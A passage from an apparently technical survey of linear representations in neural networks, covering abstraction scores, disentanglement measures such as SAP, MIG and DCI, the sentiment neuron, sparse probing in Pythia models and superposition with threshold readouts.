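Yang and colleagues proved a general version of this for infinitely wide layers. ReLU, leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them) and the S-shaped function erf all multiply the score by a factor between 0 and 1. For example, if the weighted sums consist only of equally strong shape and colour components, their formula shows the score falling from 1 before ReLU to about 0.47 after it.

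Wei and Yang proved that, in image classifiers, only the activation function can improve separability within a layer. In these networks the activation function also lowers the abstraction score, so a layer can make classes easier to separate while making the separating direction less consistent across contexts.

In a linear network, targets without any interaction lead to a perfect score whatever the inputs are, but this is not true of ReLU networks. Yang and colleagues analysed ReLU networks on centred data in which shape and colour are equally strong, and found that the score before activation ends at 1 only if $\nu_x$ is at most 1. As $\nu_x$ increases without limit, the score approaches −1, so that the direction from circle to square among red objects leads from square to circle among blue ones. ReLU networks therefore depend more on the geometry of the inputs, and less on that of the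 targets, than linear networks do.

Networks with erf stay close to the linear theory if they mostly use the function's nearly straight middle part. This may explain why, in earlier experiments, Matteo Alleman, Jack Lindsey and Stefano Fusi often saw higher scores with tanh, another S-shaped function, than with ReLU.

### Tests on ResNets, DINOv3 and Gemma 4

Yang and colleagues tested the main predictions on 3dshapes, a collection of computer-generated images of simple objects in a room. They used images of red and blue cubes and spheres, in which the object's size and orientation and the colours of the floor and walls varied. They trained small ResNets to output shape, colour and a weaker interaction term, using AdamW, a relative of SGD that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

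Over 20 runs per setting, the highest score reached in training fell as the initial weights got larger. In networks of 2, 4, 6 and 8 blocks, all with $\nu_y = 0.25$, the final score rose with depth. In the 8-block networks, it also rose from the first block to the last. In a separate convolutional network, the score did not rise steadily, and it levelled off well below 1. These networks break several of the theory's assumptions, so the tests support the direction of each prediction but not the exact formulas.

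The claim about activation functions suggests that changing those functions in a trained network could give better probes. Each transformer block contains a small two-layer network with an activation function, often GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Yang and colleagues replaced GELU with a function that leaves its input unchanged, one block at a time, and measured the score on that block's output. In DINOv3, a large vision model, this raised or preserved the score for shape in all 24 blocks. In the unmodified network, the score tended to rise from block to block.

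In Gemma 4 E2B, a language model from Google, they studied 18 translation concepts, such as English to Spanish, each with 80 word pairs, such as "man" and "hombre". They scored each concept by the average cosine between the difference vectors of any two of its pairs. Removing the nonlinearity in the last block raised the score for all 18 concepts, from 0.207 to 0.242 on average. They also fitted a probe on 40 of the pairs to tell the languages apart and tested it on the other 40. Removing the nonlinearity raised the probe's average accuracy from 94.4% to 95.3%, and accuracy fell for only one concept.

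That gain is small. Each test contained 80 words, so the average improvement is less than one extra correct word per concept, and the only decline, for French and Spanish, is one word. Many of the concepts involve English, so the 18 tests aren't independent. The consistent rise in the score is better evidence for the theory than the change in accuracy.

A probe can be 94% accurate even when the score is only 0.2. The score for Gemma compares individual word pairs, whereas the theory compares class averages. Each difference vector contains peculiarities of its two words, which lower the cosines, but a probe fitted on 40 pairs can average many of them out.

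### Several tasks, or the next word

Before this theory, there were two main explanations for why training might produce shared directions. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, attributed them to learning several tasks at once. They found the effect in feedforward networks trained by supervised learning and by reinforcement learning, in which the network learns from rewards. The resulting representations also made it possible to generalise reliably to new tasks and to learn from few examples.

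Yang and colleagues' formula suggests that the choice of tasks matters more than the number. If a network has one output for "is it a square?" and another for "is it red?", the targets contain no interaction and $\nu_y$ is 0. If it has four outputs, one for each combination of shape and colour, $\nu_y$ is 1, although the labels contain exactly the same information. (Neural collapse with these four classes also leads to a score of 0.)

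Yang and colleagues describe a later proof by Bin Wang, Johnston and Fusi that the last layer has a perfect abstraction score when the loss is as low as possible, however many concepts there are. The proof doesn't cover what happens before training reaches that point. Real networks often stop short of a perfect score. By the formula for $\alpha_\infty$, one reason may be that interactions in both the inputs and the targets can keep the score below 1 indefinitely.

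The second explanation is specific to language models. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), Yibo Jiang and co-workers studied how gradient descent affects a model's output vectors, one for each possible next word. Full next-word training was too complicated to analyse, so they kept the activation vectors fixed and let gradient descent change only the output vectors. They proved that concepts then become linear in the output vectors. Yang and colleagues explain that this means the abstraction score approaches 1 as training continues. Jiang and co-workers also argue that the activation and output vectors tend to align when gradient descent trains both.

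The analysis uses ordinary gradient descent instead of SGD, which the paper justifies by noting that the two behave very similarly when the learning rate is small enough. The theorem also covers only the final layer, a more serious limit that Lee and colleagues stressed.

Even for the final layer, Gemma's average of 0.207 on translation concepts is far from 1. This doesn't refute the theorem, since Yang and colleagues measured activation vectors for isolated words rather than output vectors. Next-word training may also have a larger $\nu_y$ than ordinary classification, because the target is a word sampled from many possible continuations.

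### What happens to features the task doesn't need

Shape information has no obvious use in a network trained only to classify colours. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested whether such a network loses this information or keeps it without using it. Each image showed one of ten shapes, with one of ten textures, in one of ten colours. They trained AlexNet (an older convolutional network) and ResNet-50 to classify one feature while the other two varied independently. They fitted linear probes for all three features before and after training.

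In untrained networks, probes could decode every feature from the upper layers with better than chance accuracy. Colour was the easiest to decode, with perfect accuracy from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, followed by shape and then texture. On another set of images, which showed large letters made of copies of smaller ones, probes on the same untrained layer identified both the large and the small letter with over 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%.

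Training made the feature that the task required easier to decode, unless the probe was already perfect before training. The two irrelevant features became harder to decode, but probes still recovered them better than chance. So when a probe finds shape in a network trained on colour, SGD may still have made shape harder to decode than it was in the untrained network.

The linear theory doesn't predict this loss. If a component is absent from the targets, its $b$ is 0 in the growth equation, so it keeps its starting strength throughout training. Hermann and Lampinen's networks had activation functions and weight decay. Either could explain the difference, but their experiments don't separate the two.

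They also looked at features that always occur together, as the digits and photographs did in Shah and co-workers' images. The probes read colour much better than shape when both predicted the label perfectly, and shape better than texture when those two did. In AlexNet, training sometimes made the less readable feature harder to read than it had been before, even though it predicted the label perfectly. In each case, the feature that was easier to read after training had also been easier to read in the untrained network. Probing the untrained network, which takes little compute, may therefore help predict which of several useful features training will favour.

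Like Shah and co-workers, Hermann and Lampinen found that a network may give up some accuracy for an easier feature. They trained a small network on 32 bits. Half of the bits contained an easy feature that a linear rule could read, and the other half contained a hard one that required XOR. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when the easy feature matched it only 80% of the time. A linear probe could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Single input bits from the unused half remained readable with about 80% accuracy, but the combination of bits, which the network would have had to compute, was missing.

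### Two and three in digits, fingers, dots and spheres

Red and blue cubes look very similar, so a harder test of a shared direction is whether a network's representation changes in the same way from two to three for handwritten digits as for raised fingers. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested this on the final layers of 46 trained vision models. They used four types of scene: handwritten digits, hands with raised fingers, groups of dots, and computer-generated spheres.

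Photographs of two fingers have no exact counterparts that differ only in having a third finger, so Sonthalia and colleagues matched each "two" with a "three" from the same type of scene, choosing the pairs that minimised the total distance between their activation vectors. Within each scene type, they measured the cosine between each pair's difference vector and the average of the other pairs' difference vectors. Across scene types, they compared the difference vectors with the average from the other type. They counted a result as evidence of a shared direction if it was significantly higher than for random pairs of images.

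The result was significant in 100% of cases within a single type of scene, but in only 46.9% across types. The first figure is not very surprising, because if the average "two" and the average "three" have different activation vectors, most difference vectors will point somewhat in the same direction. Almost any pair of classes would meet this condition. The comparison was also with random image pairs rather than an untrained network, so it doesn't show how much of the structure comes from training.

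The results across scenes depended strongly on how the model was trained. For a vision transformer trained on category labels, the cosines within each scene type ranged from 0.45 to 0.59, but 8 of the 12 comparisons between types showed no significant alignment, and the other four had cosines of only 0.03 to 0.05. For CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions, all 12 comparisons were significant, with cosines from 0.08 to 0.29. For SigLIP, another caption-trained model, the cosines ranged from 0.17 to 0.54. Significant alignment can therefore still be weak, and CLIP's directions for two and three are far from identical.

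Captions are a plausible explanation for this difference. The word "three" can describe fingers, dots or spheres, so training a model to match images with captions encourages it to represent "three" with the same direction in all of these scenes. Training on category labels such as "truck" creates no comparable pressure to share a direction. But the models also differ in other ways, including their training data, and Sonthalia and colleagues don't claim that captions are the cause.

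Across nine other concepts, the share of significant results between scene types varied widely:

| Change | Significant across scene types |
|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 94.6% |
| Foggy to sunny | 85.5% |
| Ancient to modern | 81.7% |
| Bright to dark | 77.2% |
| Ripe to unripe | 68.5% |
| Clean to dirty | 51.8% |
| Cooked to raw | 44.7% |
| Dry to wet | 18.3% |

Directions seem to transfer best when the concept has similar visual cues in each setting. Dogs and horses differed in style between scene types, such as photographs and sketches, but their outlines stayed much the same. Signs of age such as wrinkles can appear on both faces and hands. This pattern fits the theory's conclusion that the geometry of the inputs matters.

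Sonthalia and colleagues then used the direction from two to three in one type of scene as a probe to classify images from another. Models with more closely aligned directions were more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.77. As in Yang and colleagues' formula, the cutoff didn't come from the original type of scene. They set it using five labelled images of each number from the new type, so even the successful probes needed ten labelled images to tell two from three there. Truth probes on language models have a similar problem when the topic or wording changes.

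## Disentanglement benchmarks and cutoffs on a single unit

Disentanglement requires each underlying factor of the data, such as an object's shape or position, to have its own part of the representation. This is stricter than requiring a shared direction, which can point anywhere in activation space. Disentanglement benchmarks usually define that part as one unit, so they come closest to testing whether a cutoff on a single unit is enough.

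Researchers generate the images for such a test because they need to know each image's factors exactly. dSprites, also called 2D Shapes, has one image for every combination of three shapes (heart, oval and square), 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations, which makes 737,280 images. Another common choice is 3dshapes, the set of images of simple objects in a room that Yang and colleagues used.

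Most of the networks are variational autoencoders (VAEs). An encoder network turns an image into a short list of numbers, often ten, called latent units, and a decoder network tries to rebuild the image from them. Training uses no factor labels, which come in only afterwards for scoring. For each unit $i$ the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the decoder receives a random draw from the normal distribution with that mean and variance. SGD or a close relative trains both networks to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty,

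$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i\left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - \ln\sigma_i^2 - 1\right).$$

The penalty is zero if every unit has mean 0 and variance 1 for every image, in which case the units carry no information. A unit carries information when its mean varies between images and its noise is small, and both increase the penalty. The β-VAE multiplies the penalty by a number β greater than 1, which limits how much information the encoder puts in its units. If β is too large, the encoder's output barely depends on the image. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, a 2026 paper, attributes the method's failures to this loss of information.

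### Four measures and the readouts they allow

The measure closest to a single-unit cutoff is separated attribute predictability (SAP), which Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, introduced. It scores how well each unit alone predicts each factor. For a categorical factor such as shape, one fits one or more cutoffs to the unit and records the accuracy, averaged over the categories. For a numerical factor, one fits a straight line and records $R^2$, the share of the factor's variance that the line explains. The SAP score is the gap between the best unit and the second best, averaged over the $K$ factors:

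$$\mathrm{SAP} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(S_{\text{best},k} - S_{\text{second},k}\right).$$

The β-VAE measure, which Irina Higgins and co-workers proposed along with the β-VAE, uses a linear classifier on all the units. One picks a factor, draws pairs of images that agree on it while the other factors vary, and averages the absolute difference between the two codes, unit by unit. The classifier then predicts from these averages which factor was fixed. If one unit encodes the factor, its average difference will be close to zero.

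DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. One trains a regressor to predict each factor from all the units and examines how much it relies on each unit. Completeness is high if each factor depends on one unit, and informativeness is the regressor's accuracy. Disentanglement is high if each unit serves one factor. For unit $j$ it is

$$D_j = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{jk}\log_K p_{jk},$$

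where $p_{jk}$ is the share of the unit's importance that goes to factor $k$. The overall score is an average in which more important units count for more.

The mutual information gap (MIG) has the same form as SAP, but it replaces accuracy with mutual information and divides the gap by the factor's entropy. Mutual information includes all the information about the factor that any rule could recover from a unit, even a rule that needs twenty cutoffs.

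### Turning the axes

Suppose a layer has two units that hold shape $s$ and colour $c$, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, so $h = (s, c)$. A cutoff of 0 on the first unit identifies the shape every time. A cutoff on the second unit is right only half the time, so the SAP score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the highest possible for two-way factors.

If we turn the code by 45 degrees, it becomes

$$h = \left(\frac{s - c}{\sqrt{2}},\; \frac{s + c}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

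The first unit is now 1.41 for one combination with $s = 1$, −1.41 for one with $s = -1$, and 0 for the other two, which differ in shape. The best cutoff on it therefore gets three of the four combinations right, and so does the best cutoff on the second unit. But $h_1 + h_2$ equals $\sqrt{2}\,s$, so a threshold on a weighted sum makes no mistakes.

A turn of 30 degrees separates the measures from one another:

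| | On the axes | Turned 30° | Turned 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule on both units | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstraction score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best cutoff on one unit | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| SAP, one cutoff per unit | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| β-VAE measure | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| DCI disentanglement, linear regressor | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| MIG | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At 30 degrees the first unit is $0.87s - 0.5c$, which is positive exactly when $s$ is 1, so the single-unit cutoff is still perfect. But the second unit now also depends on shape, which halves the SAP score. MIG drops to 0 because each unit now takes four distinct values, which are enough to determine both factors, though one of the factors requires several cutoffs. The DCI score depends on the regressor. A linear regressor uses both units for each factor and gives 0.05, but a decision tree needs only one split on one unit for each factor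 and would give 1.

None of the four measures directly tests whether a cutoff on a single unit is enough. SAP's table of scores includes the relevant number, the best unit's entry, but the final score subtracts the runner-up's. Kumar and colleagues did this deliberately, because a high best entry doesn't rule out that other units hold the factor too. If a code stores every factor twice, a cutoff on either copy works perfectly. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) tested several measures on such a code in *Measuring Disentanglement*, and its SAP and MIG scores were both 0.

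They also tested a code for eight factors in which each unit was the average of two neighbouring factors. The β-VAE measure gave it a perfect score, because fixing a factor reduces the differences in a pair of units unique to that factor. A cutoff at the middle of one of these units would correctly identify which half of its range a factor was in only 75% of the time.

SAP has a different problem with numerical factors. In *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019) took two factors between −1 and 1 and stored the fifteenth power of each in its own unit. This code scored only 0.32 on SAP because a straight line fits the fifteenth power badly. But the fifteenth power rises whenever the factor does, so a cutoff on a single unit can still perfectly separate factor values above any chosen level from those below it.

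Existing disentanglement measures penalise rotation, and we need that sensitivity to tell whether a threshold on a single unit is enough. Carbonneau and colleagues consider it a defect, because a rotated code keeps the factors just as independent. Their view seems right for someone who wants to know whether the information is neatly organised.

### SAP scores on shapes and faces

Kumar and colleagues introduced SAP together with a new kind of VAE, the DIP-VAE, which adds a penalty for correlations between units. Version I applies it to the encoder's means, and version II to the noisy values that the decoder receives. On dSprites they reported:

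| Network | β-VAE measure (%) | SAP | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 81.3 | 0.04 | 0.0017 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 80.7 | 0.08 | 0.0032 |
| β-VAE, β = 60 | 95.7 | 0.55 | 0.0113 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 98.7 | 0.19 | 0.0018 |
| DIP-VAE-II, weak penalty | 95.3 | 0.22 | 0.0023 |
| DIP-VAE-II, strong penalty | 98.0 | 0.53 | 0.0079 |

In the plain VAE, the best unit for a factor scored only slightly higher than the second best. A large β widened the gap, but every image the network generated looked like a hazy blob. DIP-VAE-I scored highest on the β-VAE measure but fairly low on SAP. Kumar and colleagues explain that its penalty keeps every unit active, so it may split one factor across several units when there are more units than factors.

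They also trained these networks on CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with yes-or-no labels such as "male" and "wearing a hat". The SAP scores there ranged from 0.35 to 3.93, which must be percentages, since SAP can't exceed 1. So even in the highest-scoring network, the most accurate unit for an attribute was on average less than four percentage points ahead of the next one.

For the same photographs, Kumar and colleagues fitted a threshold for each attribute along the line between the average code of faces with it and the average code of faces without it. This identified "male" with 83.9% accuracy in the plain VAE and 85.9% in DIP-VAE-I, and accuracy on most other attributes hardly differed between methods. The SAP score rose from 0.35 to 3.69. The penalty therefore did far more to concentrate attributes in individual units than to improve linear classification.

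### Why unlabelled images can't settle the axes

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) that no method can find the true factors from unlabelled images alone, unless it makes assumptions that happen to suit the data. Suppose two independent factors $u_1$ and $u_2$, each with a standard normal distribution, determine every image. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives $v_1$ and $v_2$, which are also independent standard normal variables and determine the same images with the same probabilities. A learner that sees only the images cannot tell which pair is the true one, and a code with one unit for each $u$ mixes $v_1$ and $v_2$ in both units.

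The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution. There are always infinitely many alternative sets of factors that have the same distribution and in which every new factor depends on every old one. (One way to build them is to stretch each factor until its distribution is normal, rotate, and undo the stretching.)

The theorem doesn't cover two-valued factors, and for those, rotation alone would not mislead a learner that looks for independent units. In the 45-degree example, one unit is zero exactly when the other isn't, so the units are no longer independent. But shape and the XOR of shape and colour are also two independent ±1 factors that determine the same four kinds of image, so a learner can't identify colour from independence alone.

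Real methods do make assumptions, so Locatello and colleagues tested how well those assumptions work. They trained 14,400 models, using six kinds of VAE, eight datasets, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination. The seed fixes things like the starting weights. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in a disentanglement score. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the seed. A lucky seed often let a model with a bad setting outscore an unlucky one with a good setting.

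The study found no quantity computable without labels, such as the reconstruction error, that reliably identified the lucky runs. Settings didn't transfer well either. A setting that worked on one dataset matched or beat a random choice on another dataset in 59.6% of trials when the measure stayed the same, and in 52.7% when the measure changed too.

Part of the problem is that most of the methods act on the noisy values that the decoder receives, while researchers usually look at the means of those values. The penalties generally made the noisy values less correlated, as intended, but in the β-VAE a stronger penalty made the means more correlated.

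The measures also ranked models differently. Two networks trained on 3dshapes looked about equally disentangled when Locatello and colleagues varied one unit at a time and inspected the decoded images. One had a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, and the other had 0.33 and 0.94. On the same dataset, *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) found that DIP-VAE-II had the highest DCI score, 0.867, while the β-VAE had the highest MIG and SAP scores, which were only 0.169 and 0.224.

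Locatello and colleagues tested the claim that disentanglement makes later learning easier. They trained classifiers to predict the factors from each code, then divided the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000. More disentangled codes did not reliably have a higher ratio. The clearest exception was on the 3dshapes dataset with boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees into one classifier.

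That exception makes sense, because a decision tree splits on one unit at a time and so benefits when a factor has its own unit. The other classifier was logistic regression, a linear rule. With the usual penalty on squared weights, rotating the code does not change its predictions, so there was little reason to expect alignment with the axes to help. Locatello and colleagues also caution that few of their models were well disentangled, and they cite studies in which disentanglement helped with fairness and abstract visual reasoning.

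### What can favour individual axes

If unlabelled data can't determine the axes, any preference has to come from the network, the penalty or additional information about the factors.

In a VAE, the preference for axis-aligned codes comes from the noise, which the encoder adds to each unit separately. Suppose the decoder needs one factor to within a standard deviation of 0.1 but tolerates 0.5 for the other. If each factor has its own unit, the encoder can set the noise levels to 0.1 and 0.5. In a code rotated by 45 degrees, the noise in each unit affects both factors equally, so both units need a standard deviation of 0.1 to protect the more sensitive factor. By the penalty formula, this raises the penalty by about 1.5 per image, while the $\mu_i^2$ terms add up to the same total as before. Training therefore favours the axes only because the factors tolerate different amounts of noise. Horizontal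 and vertical position presumably tolerate about the same amount, so rotating their code would not increase the penalty.

ReLU also favours the axes, but a VAE's latent units usually have no such activation function. The decoder starts by taking weighted sums of these units, so it can undo any rotation of them. In hidden layers that do use ReLU, the favoured axes needn't match the factors a person would name. In Glasgow's XOR network, for example, each useful unit responded to one combination of inputs.

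Sparsity means that most units are close to zero for any given input. A common way to encourage it is to penalise the sum of the absolute activations. If only one factor is present at a time, the code (1, 0) has a penalty of 1, and rotating it by 45 degrees raises the penalty to 1.41, so the penalty encourages codes aligned with the axes. But if both factors are always present, as shape and colour are, the code (1, 1) has a penalty of 2, and rotating it to (0, 1.41) lowers the penalty to 1.41. In that case the penalty encourages the rotation, after which a cutoff on a single unit no longer works.

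Weak supervision gives the learner some information about the factors without labelling every image. For example, consecutive video frames often differ in only a few factors. If two images differ only in shape, one unit changes in an aligned code but two change in a rotated code, so a training method can favour aligned codes by rewarding changes confined to few units. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the learner sees only single, unlabelled images.

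### Training on ten tasks at once

Ordinary supervised training might also produce disentangled units if the network has to solve enough tasks. Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, using dSprites, 3dshapes and MPI3D, a set of photographs of a robotic arm. They made ten tasks for each dataset by feeding the true factors into ten networks with random weights and using the outputs as targets. All ten tasks shared one encoder, and each had its own smaller network on top.

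The encoder's codes scored higher on most measures than those of an untrained encoder or of encoders trained on a single task. On 3dshapes, DCI disentanglement was 0.15 after training on all ten tasks, 0.01 after training on one, and 0.03 before training. The score fell to 0.05 when the tasks shared a single network on top of the encoder instead of each having its own.

Maziarka and colleagues conclude that disentanglement appears naturally in multi-task training. That is fair relative to the baselines, but the absolute scores are very low. MIG was between 0.04 and 0.08, and SAP was 0.01 on dSprites, 0.04 on 3dshapes and 0.02 on MPI3D. Hardly any factor had a unit that predicted it much better than the next-best unit did. On dSprites, the SAP score was no better than the average for single-task encoders.

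This may be because the random networks used to make the tasks had normally distributed first-layer weights, which favour no particular direction among the factors. Rotating the factors would have produced an equally likely set of tasks, so the tasks did not favour aligning the encoder's units with the original factors. Multi-task theories of shared directions, like Johnston and Fusi's, don't have this problem because a shared direction can point anywhere.

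Informativeness, which measures how well all the units together predict the factors, rose much more clearly. On 3dshapes it was 0.40 in the untrained encoder, 0.28 on average after training on one task, and 0.53 after training on all ten. The drop after a single task resembles what Hermann and Lampinen found for features that a task doesn't need.

Maziarka and colleagues also reversed the question and trained networks for the ten tasks on frozen codes from three kinds of autoencoder. FactorVAE, a VAE that penalises dependence between units, produced the most disentangled codes by most measures but never the lowest error. The true factors worked best on 3dshapes and MPI3D, and worst on dSprites. They call the result inconclusive.

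### When the factors are correlated

Every combination of factors appears equally often in generated datasets, but some are rare in real data. For example, Kumar and colleagues note that few women in CelebA have beards. Suppose shape and colour each have their own unit, but 90% of the squares are red and 90% of the circles are blue. A cutoff on the shape unit still identifies the shape perfectly, but a cutoff on the colour unit now identifies it with 90% accuracy, so the SAP score falls from 0.5 to 0.1 although the encoder hasn't changed.

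*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) found the same weakness in MIG. With at least five factors in the simulated data, the score for an encoder of constant quality fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 as the correlation between factors rose from 0 to 0.99. When one factor was a function of others, DCI could penalise a code that recovered every factor in its own unit. Both measures needed at least about 500 examples to be reliable.

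Researchers still use these measures. For example, *LatentVerse* (2026), a framework for evaluating representations, reports DCI, MIG and SAP together. None of them replaces the direct test, which is simple when labels are available. One picks the best unit and cutoff for a concept on one set of images, then measures the accuracy on new images in which the other factors are balanced. Comparing this with the accuracy of a linear probe on the whole layer, tested on the same new images, shows how much accuracy is lost by using only one unit.

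## The sentiment neuron, and concepts that share neurons

The best-known concept that can be detected with a cutoff on one unit is whether a review is positive or negative. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a single-layer LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network learned to predict each byte (roughly one character) from the ones before it, without any sentiment labels. They trained it with Adam, another relative of SGD, for one pass through the data, which took about a month.

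Radford and colleagues then froze the network and fitted a linear probe to its activations at the end of each review. One unit contributed far more than the others. On IMDB film reviews, a cutoff on this unit alone classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units.

They also fixed the unit's value while the network generated text. At 1, the network wrote favourable reviews, and at −1 it wrote complaints, though some of these included a positive sentence. The paper prints only a few random samples and doesn't count how often the intervention worked, but the result is still evidence that the network uses the unit.

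It is unclear why a single unit came to hold sentiment. Radford and colleagues suggest that sentiment is very useful for predicting the rest of a review. They also suggest that the LSTM's gates, like ReLU, may favour individual axes because they act on each unit separately.

### Nearly enough, but not needed

OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), a summary of the work for a general audience, states that the unit contains "almost all of the sentiment signal". Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by fitting linear probes with and without the unit, on short film reviews (SST and MR), short customer reviews (CR) and the longer IMDB reviews. The accuracies in per cent were:

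| Units the probe reads | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |

IMDB is the most favourable of the four datasets for the sentiment unit. On SST, the unit alone makes about 39% more mistakes than the full layer. Removing it makes little difference on any of the datasets, so the other units must hold most of the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most sets did better on SST than the sentiment unit. A few other single units nearly matched the sentiment unit, which would give sentiment a low SAP score even though a single-unit cutoff works well.

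These results don't contradict the intervention, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the probe's input rather than from the running network. They measured where a probe can find sentiment, not what the network relies on. Their own retrained network and one from Nvidia both developed a similar unit, with the sign reversed, so the unit wasn't an accident of one training run.

The final activations reflect the tone of the latest words more than the verdict of the whole review. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every SST review reduced the full probe's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%. A probe that used the average activations over the whole review still reached 89.13%.

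### Limiting how many units a probe may read

Sentiment could be an unusual case, especially in a network trained only on reviews. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for over 100 features in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which are linear probes that may read at most $k$ units, and varied $k$ from 256 down to 1. The probes read units right after the GELU activation function, where individual axes have some special status.

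In the early layers, they looked for units that detect compound words such as "social security". The probe had to distinguish the phrase from others that shared only one of its words. Many single units did this almost perfectly. But on ordinary text, the same units were also active for many unrelated phrases, so a cutoff that worked on the test would constantly give false positives. Adding up the activations of three such units separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed. All three units were active for this phrase, but the other phrases that activated them mostly differed.

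Single units in the middle layers did much better, particularly at identifying the kind of text being processed. Some were active almost only in French text, others in Go code or US patent documents. Setting the French unit to zero increased the prediction error on French text by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest, and left other text nearly unaffected. The network therefore uses the unit, but a large model depends much less on any one unit.

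On average, features became more concentrated in a few units as models grew. This was true of programming languages and facts about people, but parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some simple features, such as words in capitals, were more concentrated in the smaller models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model has room for separate units for abbreviations, constants in code and capitals used for shouting online, so no single unit covers all words in capitals.

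The concept of falsehood never fitted into a few units. On a set of true and false statements, accuracy kept improving until the probe was given about 1,024 units, when it reached 90% in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even this probe detected unexpected words rather than falsehood.

A concept can need several units without sharing them with unrelated concepts. "Athlete" might need five units because the model has one for each of five sports. It's also hard to confirm that a unit responds to only one thing. A unit that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers scored above 0.95 out of 1 on the test data, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity on the wider text. Most of the rest came from section headings, which a random sample of non-titles rarely includes.

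### Three features in two dimensions

The storage of more features than a layer has units is called superposition. The smallest interesting case has three features and two units. Let $z_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 if not, and place the three directions 120 degrees apart:

$$h = z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 + z_3a_3, \qquad a_1 = (1, 0),\; a_2 = (-0.5, 0.87),\; a_3 = (-0.5, -0.87).$$

To read a feature, take the dot product of $h$ with its direction and apply a cutoff of 0.25:

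| Active features | $a_1 \cdot h$ | $a_2 \cdot h$ | $a_3 \cdot h$ | Features above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 and 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

By symmetry, the rule works whenever at most two features are active. When all three are active, their directions cancel and $h$ is the same as when none are, so no readout of any kind can distinguish the two cases.

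Each feature here has a fully shared direction, because switching it on always adds the same vector ($a_1$ for feature 1, for example). But only feature 1 has a single-unit cutoff. Neither unit has a cutoff that detects feature 2, because the first unit is −0.5 whether feature 2 or feature 3 is active alone, and the second is 0 both when neither is active and when both are.

No cleverer arrangement of the directions would help if every combination could occur. Suppose a layer stores $m$ yes-or-no features along directions $a_i$, and a threshold on $b_i \cdot h$ reads feature $i$. The other features can raise or lower this sum, and in the worst case the threshold works only if

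$$b_i \cdot a_i > \sum_{j \ne i} |b_i \cdot a_j|.$$

If this holds for every feature, then in the matrix of products $b_i \cdot a_j$, each diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Such a matrix is invertible, which requires at least $m$ units. So under a linear encoding, superposition with threshold readouts is possible only if some combinations of features never occur, or if we accept errors when they do.

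Those errors do less harm when features are rare. If each of the three features is independently active 1% of the time, all three coincide once in a million inputs, whereas at 50% they coincide once in eight. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the benefit of storing a feature is proportional to its frequency $p$, but two such features coincide with probability $p^2$. Consistent with this, Nelson Elhage and co-workers found in 2022 that small networks trained to store independent features showed more superposition when the features were rarer. Phrases are an extreme case, because the current word can't complete both "social security" and "prime factors".

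Features that vary in strength are harder to read with a cutoff. If feature 1 is active at strength 1 and feature 2 at 0.6, then $a_2 \cdot h$ is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, which is below the cutoff even though feature 2 is active.

### How many features fit

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how many units $d$ a layer needs to store $m$ features if at most $k$ are active at once. They distinguished two parts of the linear representation hypothesis. The first is that the layer's activations are a weighted sum of feature directions, and the second is that a weighted sum of those activations recovers each feature.

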